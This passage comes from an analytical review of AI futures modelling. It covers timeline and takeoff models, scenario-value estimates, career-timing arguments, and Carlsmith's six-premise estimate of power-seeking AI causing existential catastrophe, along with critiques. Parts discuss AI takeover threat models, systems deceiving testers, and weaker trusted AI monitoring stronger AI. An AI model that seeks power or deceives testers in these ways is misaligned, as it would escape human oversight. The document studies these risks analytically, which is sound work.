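For the remaining term, *V*, the appendix assumes that nearly all the expected value of the future comes from the chance of a near-best outcome. It estimates this chance as a product of four probabilities, each conditional on avoiding takeover and on success at the steps before it.

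| Probability of avoiding or achieving | Taylor 2027 | Taylor 2035 | Taylor 2045 | MacAskill 2027 | MacAskill 2035 | MacAskill 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding control of nearly everything by fewer than 20 people | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| Avoiding other catastrophes | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Giving influence to people with good enough values | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
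| Avoiding serious errors in reflecting on values or combining them | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
| Product, as printed | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

Taylor's first row shows how the contributors reason. In the 2027 scenario, she gives the United States an 85% chance of a decisive strategic advantage, a lead big enough to overpower every rival, and gives China 10%. She puts the chance of extreme concentration of power at about 22% if the United States gets that lead and about 50% if China does. The total risk is 0.85 × 22% + 0.10 × 50%, or about 24%, which leaves a 76% chance of avoiding that outcome. In the 2045 scenario, the risk of a coup in a leading United States falls to 7%, but China's chance of the lead rises to 50%. A Chinese lead then accounts for about 25 of the 27 percentage points of risk. The middle scenario does best because American coups have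 become less likely and a Chinese lead is still fairly unlikely.

The products give thresholds for choosing which scenario to work on. On MacAskill's figures, the future is worth 1.54 times as much in the 2035 scenario as in the 2027 one, so someone working to reduce takeover risk should concentrate on the 2027 scenario only if they could reduce the risk at least 1.54 times as much there. On Taylor's figures, the threshold is 1.29 times. These thresholds assume the two scenarios are equally likely. For someone who thinks the 2035 scenario is twice as likely, they double to about 3.1 on MacAskill's figures and 2.6 on Taylor's.

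The comparison with 2045 contains a small error that doesn't change the ranking. Taylor's four probabilities for that scenario multiply to about 0.157, not 0.14, so the future is worth about 1.75 times as much in 2035 as in 2045, rather than the printed 1.93.

The note gives extreme concentration of power as the main reason why the early scenario has a less valuable future, which is harder to reconcile with the table. The first row gives 2035 an advantage over 2027 of only 5% to 8%, while each of the last two rows gives it 10% to 22%. The third row also partly reflects concentration of power, since the contributors worry there about control by, say, 100 people. The fourth row does not reflect it, and MacAskill says he is particularly unconfident about that row. If he had given 2027 the same figure as 2035 there, his threshold would fall from 54% to about 30%.

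The exercise still changed its contributors' minds. They had expected the future to be most valuable if AI arrived late, because early arrival seemed chaotic. They had not fully appreciated how much more likely a Chinese lead would become. They think the main lesson is the conceptual one that people trying to prevent a takeover should also consider how valuable the future would be if they succeed.

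For trajectory work, Taylor and MacAskill tentatively recommend scenarios around 2045. They expect *p* to be higher if AI arrives late, because people will have done more safety research and a slower takeoff would let developers use weaker, trusted AI systems to monitor stronger ones. But a late arrival could also lower *p*, because today's systems learn from human writing and may be unusually easy to give human values, whereas later AI is more likely to come from some other method. They can't say whether Δ*V* rises or falls with time, because planners will understand the problem better, but the people now working on AI safety will probably have less influence over whoever is in the lead.

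This recommendation is weaker than the one for takeover work because it depends mostly on *p*, which the note doesn't estimate. If the chance of avoiding takeover were 70% in the 2027 scenario and 90% in the 2045 one, trajectory work would have only about 1.3 times as much leverage in the later scenario. A modest difference in probability or in Δ*V* would reverse the order.

### The case for planning around early arrival

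*Timelines to what?*, from Multiplier, the newsletter of the charitable funder Coefficient Giving, reaches the opposite conclusion about a career decision. In its example, someone can either start an entry-level policy job in January 2027 or first spend two years on a master's degree. The degree would make each later year of work 40% more effective until the end of 2036, after which it makes no difference.

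If the student treats a median arrival date at the end of 2033 as a deadline, starting work immediately and getting the degree first come out equal, because seven years of ordinary work equal five years at 1.4 times the effect. If the student uses a distribution of arrival dates, the degree is slightly better. Multiplier then argues that the student should care less about what AI can do in a given year than about when people will make the decisions that matter most for its effects. Many of those decisions will come after the usual milestones. Multiplier uses Ryan Greenblatt's rough figures, which put 15% of the importance before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and 40% later. Counting the years through 2036, the degree scores 1.4 × (25 + 20) = 63 and starting work immediately scores 15 + 25 + 20 = 60.

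Adding leverage reverses the result. Greenblatt argues that fewer people are working on early scenarios, and that planners can target their work better in those scenarios because the likely companies, techniques and political leaders are already known. Multiplier therefore counts the years before 2029 three times as heavily as those from 2029 to 2036, and the years after 2036 a third as heavily. The four shares become 44%, 24%, 19% and 13%, and starting work at once comes out ahead by about 87 to 61.

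Multiplier warns that these multipliers may be "totally wrong", since they come from a 2024 survey that asked a slightly different question. But this choice doesn't require accurate ones. The multiplier for the years after 2036 doesn't matter, because the degree makes no difference by then, and starting at once is better as long as the multiplier for the years before 2029 is above 1.2. Forethought's correction doesn't change this. If the future is worth 1.54 times as much in the later scenario, a threefold advantage in reducing risk becomes an advantage of about 1.9. This figure is rough, because the two sources divide up the years differently, but it is well above 1.2. Learning whether the true multiplier is 2 or 4 would therefore not change the student's choice.

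The size of the degree's benefit matters more. With a multiplier of 3, a degree that doubled the student's effectiveness would be as good as starting immediately, and one that more than doubled it would be better. Multiplier does not claim that nobody should make slow investments, and it leaves open whether the AI safety field's current division of effort is far from what these weights imply.

### Broad timelines and slow work

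In *Broad Timelines* (Forethought, March 2026), Ord argues for slow investments. His median date for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% interval of three to 100 years. He thinks everyone should have a distribution of roughly this shape, partly because informed people disagree so much that anyone with a narrow range has to assume many equally well-informed colleagues are mistaken. He also notes that forecasters known for one date often have broad distributions themselves. Kokotajlo, for example, gives only a 35% chance to the presidential term he considers most likely for the arrival of AI that matches top experts, so a plan for that term alone would probably have the timing wrong.

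A broad distribution does not justify choosing whichever date one likes. Ord compares a minister who does so to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. He also rejects waiting for the uncertainty to clear up, because he expects it to last until shortly before the events. In the two-action example, an answer that comes after the choice has no value.

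Ord instead recommends hedging by putting somewhat more effort into early scenarios than their probability alone would justify, because society would be least prepared for them. He thinks governments, academics and civil society do too little of this. He thinks people who already work on making the arrival of AI go well may do too much, to the point of betting on early arrival, though he admits it is hard to know everything they are working on.

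Ord argues for slow work partly because the world will have changed by the time AI arrives in a late scenario. By 2035, a financial crash might have removed today's leading companies, or export controls might have led China to build its own strong chip industry. He therefore puts less value on plans that depend on the details of today's world, and on compromises that win favour with whoever is in charge now.

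The other part concerns projects that take years to mature, such as new research fields, organisations and books. Ord had been reluctant to write another book after *The Precipice*, his 2020 book on existential risk, because he thought AI might arrive too soon. A book takes about five years to have much effect, and he gives transformative AI about a 20% chance of arriving within that time. The risk of being too late therefore removes only a fifth of the book's expected value. He guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it will remain the best about half the time once they account for AI's possible arrival.

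The 20% discount leaves out leverage, as Ord recognises when he says that work done now may be worth more because the field is neglected. Both factors fit in one formula. Let *q* be the chance that AI arrives before the slow project matures, and *L* the leverage of early scenarios relative to late ones. A quick project helps in both kinds of scenario and a slow one only in late ones. To be equally valuable, the slow project must do *k* times as much good in late scenarios, where

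*k* = 1 + *L* × *q* / (1 − *q*)

| Chance that AI arrives within five years | *L* = 1 | *L* = 3 | *L* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, as Ord estimates | 1.25 | 1.75 | 3.5 |
| 50% | 2 | 4 | 11 |

The second row is close to the timelines that Multiplier takes from Greenblatt, who gives a 50% chance that AI research will be fully automated by March 2031. That milestone may come before Ord's transformative AI. With a leverage of 3, the 40% benefit from a master's degree falls far short in either row, while a project that does ten times as much good passes easily in both. In his interview with Wiblin, recorded in July 2026, Ord gave much the same answer to people who recommend only projects with quick results. He said the chance that transformative AI arrives early might reduce a five-year project's expected value by a fifth or even half, but that this matters little if the project would otherwise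 achieve 10 or 100 times as much. He added that dreading the regret of finishing too late does not make avoiding such projects the better choice.

Ord's preferred solution is for people to specialise. The community should have somebody working on each plausible period, but no individual has to cover them all. Someone who is well placed to act now should keep at it, and someone with a rare chance to found an institution or rise to a senior government post over a decade should take it. Specialising also makes sense because the first few people to prepare for a late scenario will probably achieve more than one more person in a crowded field.

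Several replies give reasons to put more weight on early scenarios. Forethought observes that work on these scenarios keeps some of its value if AI arrives late, because it builds a research community that can move on to other problems. Researchers preparing for late arrival have to guess what AI will look like by then, and their work may be of little use if it arrives sooner. The formula leaves out this asymmetry. But Forethought also points out that putting off all slow work has a downside, since a field that takes fifteen years to build will not exist in 2042 unless somebody starts it soon.

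People already working on AI risk may also have hedged less than Ord believes. If alignment is too hard to solve by 2028, more alignment research aimed at 2028 does little to protect against early arrival, and efforts to delay AI might do more. A planner can't judge the hedge from the arrival date alone, just as the planner in the invented example couldn't choose between A and B.

Another difficulty is that Ord's markers of transformative AI could arrive years apart. They include AI that could take over if it were misaligned, AI that makes half of all people permanently unemployable, and AI that doubles the pace of technological progress. A slow project might be in time for one but too late for another. Ord accepts this looseness because he wants to forecast what he described to Wiblin as the deadline for alignment. A more precise milestone would be easier to forecast, but planners would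 then have to estimate how long before or after it that deadline falls.

Most of the remaining disagreement is about how often slow projects do ten times as much good as quick ones. Ord's examples are encouraging, but he picked them out after they had succeeded, and a funder choosing among new projects also needs to know how many similar ones failed. He and MacAskill launched Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate to effective charities, in 2009, and more than 10,000 people have since joined. AI governance was an unfamiliar idea to him about ten years ago, and the field now employs hundreds of people.

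## What is gained by modelling timelines and takeoff together?

A model can show how often an early arrival comes with a fast takeoff if it derives both from the same causes. In most such models, computing power and research effort make AI more capable, and more capable AI then does part of the research, so the next improvements come sooner.

### Davidson's compute-centric model

In 2023 Tom Davidson published an influential model of this loop for Open Philanthropy, the funder now called Coefficient Giving. He measures progress by effective compute, which is the amount of calculation that goes into training an AI system, adjusted for the quality of the algorithms. For the largest training run,

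effective compute = software quality × calculations per dollar × dollars spent

The three factors multiply, so their growth rates add. Davidson's takeoff runs from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by what people earned from them in 2020, to AI that could readily automate all of them. His best guess is that the second kind takes 10,000 times as much effective compute to train as the first (four orders of magnitude), though he considers anything from one to eight orders of magnitude plausible. In a rough calculation, human investment alone adds about half an order of magnitude a year, so takeoff lasts eight years. A more careful treatment of human investment lengthens this to about 12 years, and including AI's own work shortens it to about five.

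AI's contribution to research depends on the share of tasks it can do. If it automates a fraction *x* of research tasks, people can concentrate on the rest, which multiplies output by at least 1/(1 − *x*). Large numbers of AI workers on the automated tasks raise output further, up to 1/(1 − *x*)³ on Davidson's guess about how much the remaining human tasks limit total output. Automating half the tasks therefore speeds up research by a factor of two to eight.

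Davidson then ran the model many times, drawing each input from a range. The median takeoff lasted 2.9 years, but a tenth of runs took less than 0.8 years and a tenth took more than 12.5. The median date for full automation was 2043, ten years earlier than in Ajeya Cotra's Bio Anchors report of 2020, although both used the same estimates of the compute required. Computing power and algorithms have since improved faster than Davidson expected, and updated inputs bring his model's median forward to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

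In the model, a faster takeoff can also come with either an earlier or a later arrival. In a simplified version, effective compute grows by half an order of magnitude a year until AI can automate 20% of tasks, then 2.5 times as fast. That speedup is roughly the average effect of automation in Davidson's simulations.

| Distance from today to full automation | Part of it after the 20% mark | Length of takeoff | Full automation arrives after |
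|---|---|---|---|
| 10 orders of magnitude | 4 | 3.2 years | 15.2 years |
| 10 orders of magnitude | 2 | 1.6 years | 17.6 years |
| 6 orders of magnitude | 2 | 1.6 years | 9.6 years |

From the first row to the second, takeoff becomes faster but full automation comes later, because useful AI appears later and has less time to speed up research. Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* describes this trade-off when the total requirement is fixed. In the third row the requirement is lower, so AI arrives sooner and takeoff is still fast. Davidson is very unsure about the requirement, and across his simulations a lower requirement tends to bring a faster takeoff. If the requirement were 100,000 times lower than his median, his probability of a takeoff shorter than a year would rise from about 25% to about 40%. A planner who learns that takeoff will be faster than expected therefore needs to know why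 before changing the expected arrival date.

### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and their colleagues released in December 2025, focuses on research inside the leading AI company. Its first stage ends with the automated coder. In the second stage, AI improves at research taste, the skill of choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from them, until it becomes a superhuman AI researcher. The third stage runs from there to superintelligence.

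Effective compute is again the measure of capability:

*E* = *C* × *S*

*C* is the computing power used for training and *S* is the efficiency of the software. As *E* grows, AI automates a rising share of coding tasks along an S-shaped curve. Extra coders working in parallel bring diminishing returns, so a hundred times as many count as about ten times as much labour. Coding labour *L* and computing power for experiments *K*, each adjusted for diminishing returns, combine into experiment throughput:

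*X* = (α*K*^ρ + (1 − α)*L*^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The weight α sets the relative importance of the two. The median estimate of ρ is about −0.15, which means that neither can fully replace the other. Multiplying *X* by research taste *T* gives total research effort, and software then improves at the rate

d*S*/d*t* = *T* × *X* × *S*^(1 − β)

The exponent β sets how much harder progress becomes as software improves. At its median value of 0.315, each doubling of efficiency means researchers need about 24% more effort to keep up the same percentage growth.

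Takeoff depends heavily on whether taste improves fast enough to make up for this. Let *m* be the number of doublings of taste that come with each doubling of effective compute. If *m* is greater than β, better taste alone makes progress accelerate once AI does all the research. Each doubling of AI's contribution to research speed then takes *b* times as long as the one before, where

*b* = 2^(β/*m* − 1)

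With median inputs, *m* is 0.248, so *b* is about 1.2 and each doubling takes 20% longer than the last. But in 38% of the simulations *b* is below 1, which means each doubling takes less time than the last. Growth in computing power can also bring a quick takeoff in runs where taste alone would not.

The inputs vary in quality. The time horizons come from METR's tests, and outside estimates exist for computing power. Nobody has measured the horizon that an automated coder needs. In December, Kokotajlo's median estimate for it was three years and Lifland's was about 125 years. If horizons doubled steadily every 5.5 months, the rate they then used, it would take about two and a half years to get from the lower estimate to the higher one. To estimate how fast AI's research taste improves, they looked at how quickly AI had moved through the human range on other measures.

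Modellers have to guess whether each doubling of the time horizon comes sooner than the last, and this guess affects the date more than most. According to Thomas Kwa in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), changing it could move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

### How arrival and takeoff move together

In the AI Futures Model, early arrival tends to come with fast takeoff. *b* is below about 0.7 in 17% of all simulations, but in 35% of those where a superhuman coder, a slightly stronger milestone than the automated coder, arrives in 2027. Some inputs make AI more useful to research both before and after the superhuman coder arrives. The modellers also assumed that fast progress in coding goes with fast progress in taste, so part of the relationship is assumed.

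A late start also slows takeoff. With one set of inputs, takeoff from the automated coder to superintelligence took 2.7 years. When a member of the team changed the horizon trend so that the automated coder arrived around the start of 2040, takeoff took a little over four years. Changing a different input to delay the coder to about the same date gave a takeoff of almost the same length. This is probably because computing power grows more slowly by then.

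Kokotajlo is not sure the model is right about this. He points out that by a late date, huge amounts of computing power will have accumulated, and the first methods to succeed may be very wasteful, so developers could then make rapid gains by improving them. This matters to a funder who plans to save money and hire AI researchers during takeoff. If the model is right, the funder will have the least time to do so when AI arrives early, but if Kokotajlo's suspicion is right, a late arrival doesn't guarantee more time.

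### The 2026 updates

The forecasts moved quickly. On 2 April, Kokotajlo (2026) reported that his median for the automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. He gave four main causes:

1. The team switched to METR's revised set of tasks.
2. It added results for newly tested systems.
3. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to four, and Lifland cut his to 4.5.
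4. Kokotajlo lowered the horizon that an automated coder needs from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

The fourth change is a judgement about how to interpret the measurements. If the trend is steady, with a doubling time of four months, this change brings the date forward by about six months, a third of Kokotajlo's total shift.

In its next update, the AI Futures Project added two other ways to estimate how capable an automated coder must be. One uses the revenue of the leading AI company. The other, which the team prefers, uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. The simplest version of this method assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo puts current uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months, and the uplift of an automated coder at 20. Uplift minus one must then grow from 1 to 19, which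 takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months. If current uplift were only 1.04, which he treats as roughly a lower bound, it would take about 44 months.

Uplift is easier to interpret than a time horizon of several years, but harder to measure. Kokotajlo's estimate is based partly on surveys of Anthropic's staff, the kind of evidence that METR considers very weak. The three methods gave similar dates, which the team found somewhat encouraging. This agreement is less impressive than agreement between three independent forecasts would be, because the same people chose the inputs for all three methods and the rest of the model is shared. The team acknowledges that it may have favoured results that fitted its members' existing views, and that Lifland had seen the results of the simple uplift model before he chose his uplift inputs.

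The team also began to simulate the training run a company needs before new algorithms improve its leading system. This makes the modelled takeoff somewhat slower and lets the team test policies that limit computing power. The forecasts now assume that developers go as fast as technically feasible, so a planner who expects governments or companies to slow development has to add that delay.

### GATE and the wider economy

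The AI Futures Model takes the growth of computing power as given. In Davidson's model, investment rises by set rules once AI can readily automate about 6% of tasks. In Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a benevolent planner for the whole economy chooses how much to consume, how much to invest in AI chips and research, and how much to invest in other capital. The planner maximises total consumption over time, giving less weight to later consumption.

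GATE has three linked parts. The first turns investment into effective compute. The second turns effective compute into automated tasks and digital workers, and the third calculates the resulting economic output, some of which pays for more AI. Users can assume that displaced workers all move to the remaining tasks or all leave the workforce permanently. Users can also make the planner uncertain about how much compute is needed for automation, which may reduce early investment. With median inputs, the model predicts AGI in 2034.

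GATE can address questions that the AI Futures Model leaves out, such as whether AI's economic returns would justify the spending needed to build it. The tradeoff is a simpler model of research. GATE measures algorithmic progress on a single scale, leaves out the supply of data, and assumes a fixed list of tasks for AI to automate, although new kinds of work might appear as automation proceeds. It also omits productivity growth from research unrelated to AI.

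### A dispute about structure

New data can correct a model's numbers but may not reveal that an equation is wrong or missing. This structural uncertainty was at issue in a public dispute over the AI Futures Project's timelines model, published with *AI 2027* in April 2025. One version of the model extended METR's time-horizon trend until AI reached the horizon of a superhuman coder, and adjusted for AI's help with research. With median inputs, it predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027 if each doubling of the horizon took less time than the last, and in September 2028 if the doubling time was constant.

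In June 2025 a pseudonymous blogger, titotal, published a long critique. One of its main targets was the accelerating trend, in which each doubling took 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes five months, all the doublings together take 50 months (5 + 4.5 + 4.05 + …), so the horizon becomes infinite after 50 months wherever it starts. On this curve, growing from one hour to 2,000 hours takes about 34 months, and growing from 3.6 seconds to 2,000 hours takes about 44. Starting with a horizon a thousand times shorter therefore delays reaching 2,000 hours by only about ten months, whereas with a constant five-month doubling time the delay would be about 50 months.

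Titotal argued that little evidence supported a curve with such strong consequences, that the curve fitted METR's earlier measurements badly when extended backwards, and that many other curves fitted the same few points. Titotal also objected to how the model handled AI's help with research before the superhuman coder arrived.

Kokotajlo and Lifland accepted that the critique had found some mistakes, but maintained that superhuman coders by 2027 were still a serious possibility. They defended the accelerating trend on theoretical grounds, arguing that an AI system that beats people at tasks of every length has an infinite horizon, so if such a system is coming, the trend must reach infinity at some finite date. This is a good reason to expect the trend to accelerate eventually, but it doesn't show when the acceleration begins or how sharp it is.

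The AI Futures Model moved the superhuman coder from January 2027 to December 2031, using median inputs and an accelerating trend in both models. The team divides the five years roughly as follows:

| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| AI helps research less before it fully automates coding | 2 years |
| Experiments need computing power as well as labour | 1 year |
| Computing power and staff grow more slowly | 1 year |
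| New estimates of inputs, mostly about time horizons | 1 year |

About three of the five years came from changes to how the model works. The old model left out diminishing returns, so if AI doubled the speed of research, software efficiency would grow twice as fast forever. The team had not noticed it was making this assumption. In the new equations, the same boost fades because each improvement makes the next one harder. The team also found a bug in how the old model estimated AI's help with research between the present and the arrival of the superhuman coder.

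The new model kept the accelerating trend but let users switch it off. With Kokotajlo's other inputs from December 2025, a steady trend puts the automated coder in 2034, five years later than an accelerating one. If the doubling time is about four months, a steady trend puts it in 2030. Titotal's objection to the accelerating trend therefore still mattered to the date. The 2026 uplift method deals with the objection better because its result depends much less on whether growth accelerates.

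Another way to test structure is to build a different model and compare the answers. Kwa's has eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model, and uses no time horizons. Its research effort is

(*L*/(1 − *f*))^α × *C*^ζ

where *L* is human labour, *f* the share of research tasks that AI can do and *C* computing power. The exponents α and ζ set the returns to labour and compute. Because people work only on the tasks that remain, 99% automation gives each of those tasks 100 times as much labour. But α is only about 0.2 in the middle of Kwa's range, so research effort rises about 2.5 times.

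Kwa's median for 99% automation is 2032, close to the date Lifland then gave for the automated coder. METR concludes that the larger model's findings are fairly robust to simplification. This is useful evidence about timelines, but it isn't fully independent because Kwa based his inputs partly on other timelines models. He also spent only about 15 hours on the work and puts little weight on the exact date.

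The comparison is much less informative about takeoff, because Kwa left out research taste, the skill that drives the fastest takeoffs in the AI Futures Model. Kokotajlo trusts his own model less on takeoff than on timelines. Some obstacles to takeoff may also be missing. A July 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *The future of AI* finds that limits on doing research in parallel could delay a runaway acceleration even after AI has automated the work.

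The forecasters allow for such errors by adjusting the results by hand. Lifland had forecast the superhuman coder for 2030 when a version of the old model gave December 2028, and he now thinks 2030 looks more accurate. Brendan Halstead, who joined the forecasts in 2026, lowered the probability of an automated coder by January 2030 from the model's 70% to 60%. To allow for unknown bottlenecks, he also made takeoff last at least six months in a quarter of his simulations. These adjustments are reasonable, but they bring back the unexplained judgement that a model is meant to make explicit.

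### Alignment, actions and outcomes

All of these models describe how AI progress might unfold, but they contain little of what a strategist needs to rank actions.

| Model | Alignment difficulty | Actions | Measure of outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson's model | No | Investment follows set rules | No |
| AI Futures Model | No | Limits on computing power, since 2026 | No |
| GATE | No | Saving and investment | Consumption |
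| Kwa's model | No | No | No |

GATE comes closest to a decision model in form, because its planner chooses between actions and has a goal. But the planner values only consumption, so it has no reason to slow AI down for safety. The model could show how much output would be lost through a delay, but not how much the delay would reduce risk.

The AI Futures Model has the opposite gap. It can estimate how far a limit on computing power would delay superintelligence, but not whether the delay is worthwhile. The project recommends delay in its scenario *AI 2040*, so that judgement has to come from outside the model. Alignment appears only in Halstead's comments on his forecast, where he suggests that poorly aligned AI might be less useful for coding and so delay the automated coder. That would affect the date, but a system can be useful for coding and still be dangerous.

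Davidson says his model can't predict when AI will become aware of its situation, surpass people at deception, or kill everyone if it is misaligned. His full report describes why takeoff speed matters for such outcomes, but gives no equations for the effects. A faster takeoff leaves less time to respond to warning signs and to do alignment work on systems that resemble the dangerous ones, and makes it more likely that one group gains overwhelming power. A planner choosing between the crash programme of alignment research and better security could use the AI Futures Model to estimate the chance of early arrival, but would still have to guess how likely alignment is to be hard if AI arrives early.

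## Can the whole argument for AI risk be put into one calculation?

The models of timelines and takeoff end before anything goes wrong, but other strategists have started from the catastrophe and listed what would have to happen first. Joseph Carlsmith, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, reduced the argument to six probabilities and multiplied them. The Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) project mapped the debate as a network of questions that people could assign numbers to.

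### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) estimated the chance that AI systems will permanently take power from humanity by 2070. His argument concerns what he calls APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems. These systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or military strategy. They also make and carry out plans, and they understand what they could gain by acquiring power. Power helps with almost any goal, so an APS system with the wrong goals may try to get and keep it.

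| Premise, to hold by 2070 | Probability if the earlier premises hold | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build ones that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would, but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in this way and cause over $1 trillion of damage in total | 65% | 13.5% |
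| 5. The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. This loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

An existential catastrophe, in the last premise, is an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity.

The third premise compares the difficulty of alignment with the difficulty of building a dangerous system that seems safe. A moderately hard alignment problem is enough to satisfy it if the dangerous system is much easier to build. Carlsmith finds this premise difficult to judge. He expects ordinary testing to reveal many problems before deployment unless a system deceives its testers, and he thinks only systems with a particular set of incentives would do so. On the fourth premise, he expects smaller accidents to come first and prompt some response, but he also expects less careful developers to go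 ahead and put pressure on the rest. On the fifth, he points out that a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is still very far from the end of human control.

He would add a percentage point or two for scenarios that don't quite fit the premises. In a May 2022 note, he raised his overall estimate to more than 10% without giving new figures for the individual premises. Earlier arrival can't explain the whole increase, because the product would be only 7.9% even if the first premise were certain. He must also have become more pessimistic about at least one later premise or about scenarios outside the six premises.

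### How far small changes move the answer

Raising each of the first five probabilities by 10 percentage points increases the product from 5.1% to 12.0%, while lowering each by 10 points reduces it to 1.8%. None of these changes is large by itself, but the two results differ by a factor of more than six.

Independent errors partly cancel. If each of the six estimates is typically wrong by a factor of 1.2, the product is typically wrong by a factor of about 1.6 when the errors are independent, but by a factor of three when all six are too high or all six are too low. Someone who is generally pessimistic or optimistic about AI will tend to err in the same direction on all six. When Carlsmith entered his own low and high estimates for the premises, the answer ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate also moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and on which considerations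 he had in mind.

Open Philanthropy asked outsiders to review the argument and give their own figures. The overall estimates in the 12 published reviews run from 0.00002% to more than 77%, with a median of about 3%. It later paid for 21 superforecasters to do a similar exercise. These are some of the answers, in per cent:

| | 1. Feasible | 2. Incentives | 3. Hard to align | 4. Major failures | 5. Loss of power | 6. Catastrophe | Overall |
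|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Thorstad | 75 | 20 | 0.1 | 30 | 0.5 | 98 | 0.00002 |
| Ben Garfinkel | 30 | 80 | 15 | 50 | 30 | 75 | 0.4 |
| David Wallace | 10 | 80 | 30 | 95 | 75 | none given | 2 |
| Anonymous software engineer | 90 | 50 | 80 | 10 | 90 | 70 | 2 |
| Eli Lifland | 65 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 80 | 95 | 30 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 95 | 98 | 65 |
| Superforecasters (medians, 2023) | 80 | 90 | 58 | 25 | 5 | 40 | 1 |

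Wallace and the anonymous engineer both estimate the risk at 2%, for opposite reasons. Wallace doubts that anyone will be able to build APS systems by 2070, but his other figures imply a risk of about 17% if they can. The engineer expects APS systems to be feasible but thinks people will prevent most major failures, which implies a risk of about 2.5% if the systems are feasible. The two views have very different implications for the foundation choosing between a two-year project and a fifteen-year one. If Wallace is right, there is probably time to build a new research field, and it would have a serious problem to work on. If the engineer is right, the systems will probably arrive within the period but be much less dangerous.

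The superforecasters disagree with Carlsmith mainly about the last three premises. Their 40% for the final premise is partly an ethical judgement, because it concerns how bad it would be for humans to lose power permanently to AI. No later event could settle that the way events can settle whether APS systems exist. The estimates also depend on definitions, as the same forecasters gave an 80% chance of feasible APS systems by 2070 but only a 40% chance of AGI by then.

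### Does a long chain bias the answer downwards?

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks the number of steps largely determined Carlsmith's result. He argues in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* that people who want to appear reasonably uncertain give each step a probability close to 50%. Multiplying *n* such probabilities gives about 1/2^*n*, or 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% falls between these two figures. Critics call this way of reaching an estimate the multi-stage fallacy.

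Soares's own probabilities for a three-premise version are 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. When he then quickly estimated all six premises, he got about 69%. He took the gap as a sign that he, too, had not fully corrected for the number of steps.

Multiplying the probabilities is valid even when the premises are closely connected, as long as each probability is conditional on all the earlier premises. People find it hard to estimate probabilities this way. In an invented example, society is equally likely to be careless or careful about AI. Catastrophe requires six steps, each with an 80% chance in a careless society and a 20% chance in a careful one. Each step considered alone has a 50% chance, and multiplying six of these gives 1.6%. The actual risk is 13%, nearly all of it from the case where society is careless. A forecaster who conditioned properly would give the six steps probabilities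 of 50%, 68%, 76%, 79%, 80% and 80%, because each step that happens is further evidence that society is careless.

Carlsmith, replying to Soares, accepts that such common causes matter and says that a good breakdown should include them as separate premises. He suggests fast takeoff and general incompetence in society's response as candidates. But he also insists that some arguments do need many things to go a certain way. For example, a prediction that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats you should get a very low probability, and dividing it into steps helps show why. He sees little connection between how easy alignment is and either when AI arrives or how well society responds, so the correlations may be weaker than Soares supposes.

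On conditioning, Soares and Carlsmith disagree most sharply about the fourth and fifth premises. Soares thinks few AI systems would be able to do a trillion dollars of damage without also being able to kill everyone. If so, failures on that scale would mostly happen when humanity is about to lose power anyway, and the fifth probability should be much higher than 40%. Carlsmith said he had been thinking about revising it for this reason. They also disagree about how people would react to a major failure. Soares expects society to waste the warning, as he thinks it did with the coronavirus pandemic. Carlsmith cites the strong reactions to the Chernobyl and Three Mile Island nuclear accidents, which did much less damage.

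Carlsmith tried to check for the bias by restating the argument as three premises, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which again multiply to about 5%. The agreement is weak evidence because he had tried to keep his figures consistent across the versions, and he himself doubted that the exercise did much to remove the bias.

The direct estimates of two participants in the table are consistent with Soares's objection. Kokotajlo's six probabilities multiply to 44%, but he put the overall risk at 65%. The superforecasters' medians multiply to 0.2%, a fifth of their direct estimate. Other explanations are possible. Kokotajlo may have included catastrophes that don't meet all six premises, and the median of a group's products need not equal the product of its medians.

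### Which side has to meet all the conditions?

In the chain of premises, catastrophe requires six things to happen, and survival requires only that one of them does not. Soares thinks this structure favours low estimates of risk, and instead lists conditions for survival: at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem, and a research community that takes alignment seriously and handles it competently. He illustrates the list with probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, which are not his own estimates. If survival requires all three conditions, these give it a chance of only 22.5%.

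Carlsmith's reply is that humanity might survive without all three. If *r* is the chance of survival when at least one condition fails, and survival is certain when all three hold, the total is

P(survival) = 22.5% + 77.5% × *r*

If *r* is 50%, the chance of survival is 61%, and if *r* is 90%, it is 92%. We can therefore conclude little from the list of conditions without an estimate of *r*, and the two men disagree mostly about that estimate.

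Three philosophers have proposed another breakdown. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, name four ways in which humanity could survive for thousands of years:

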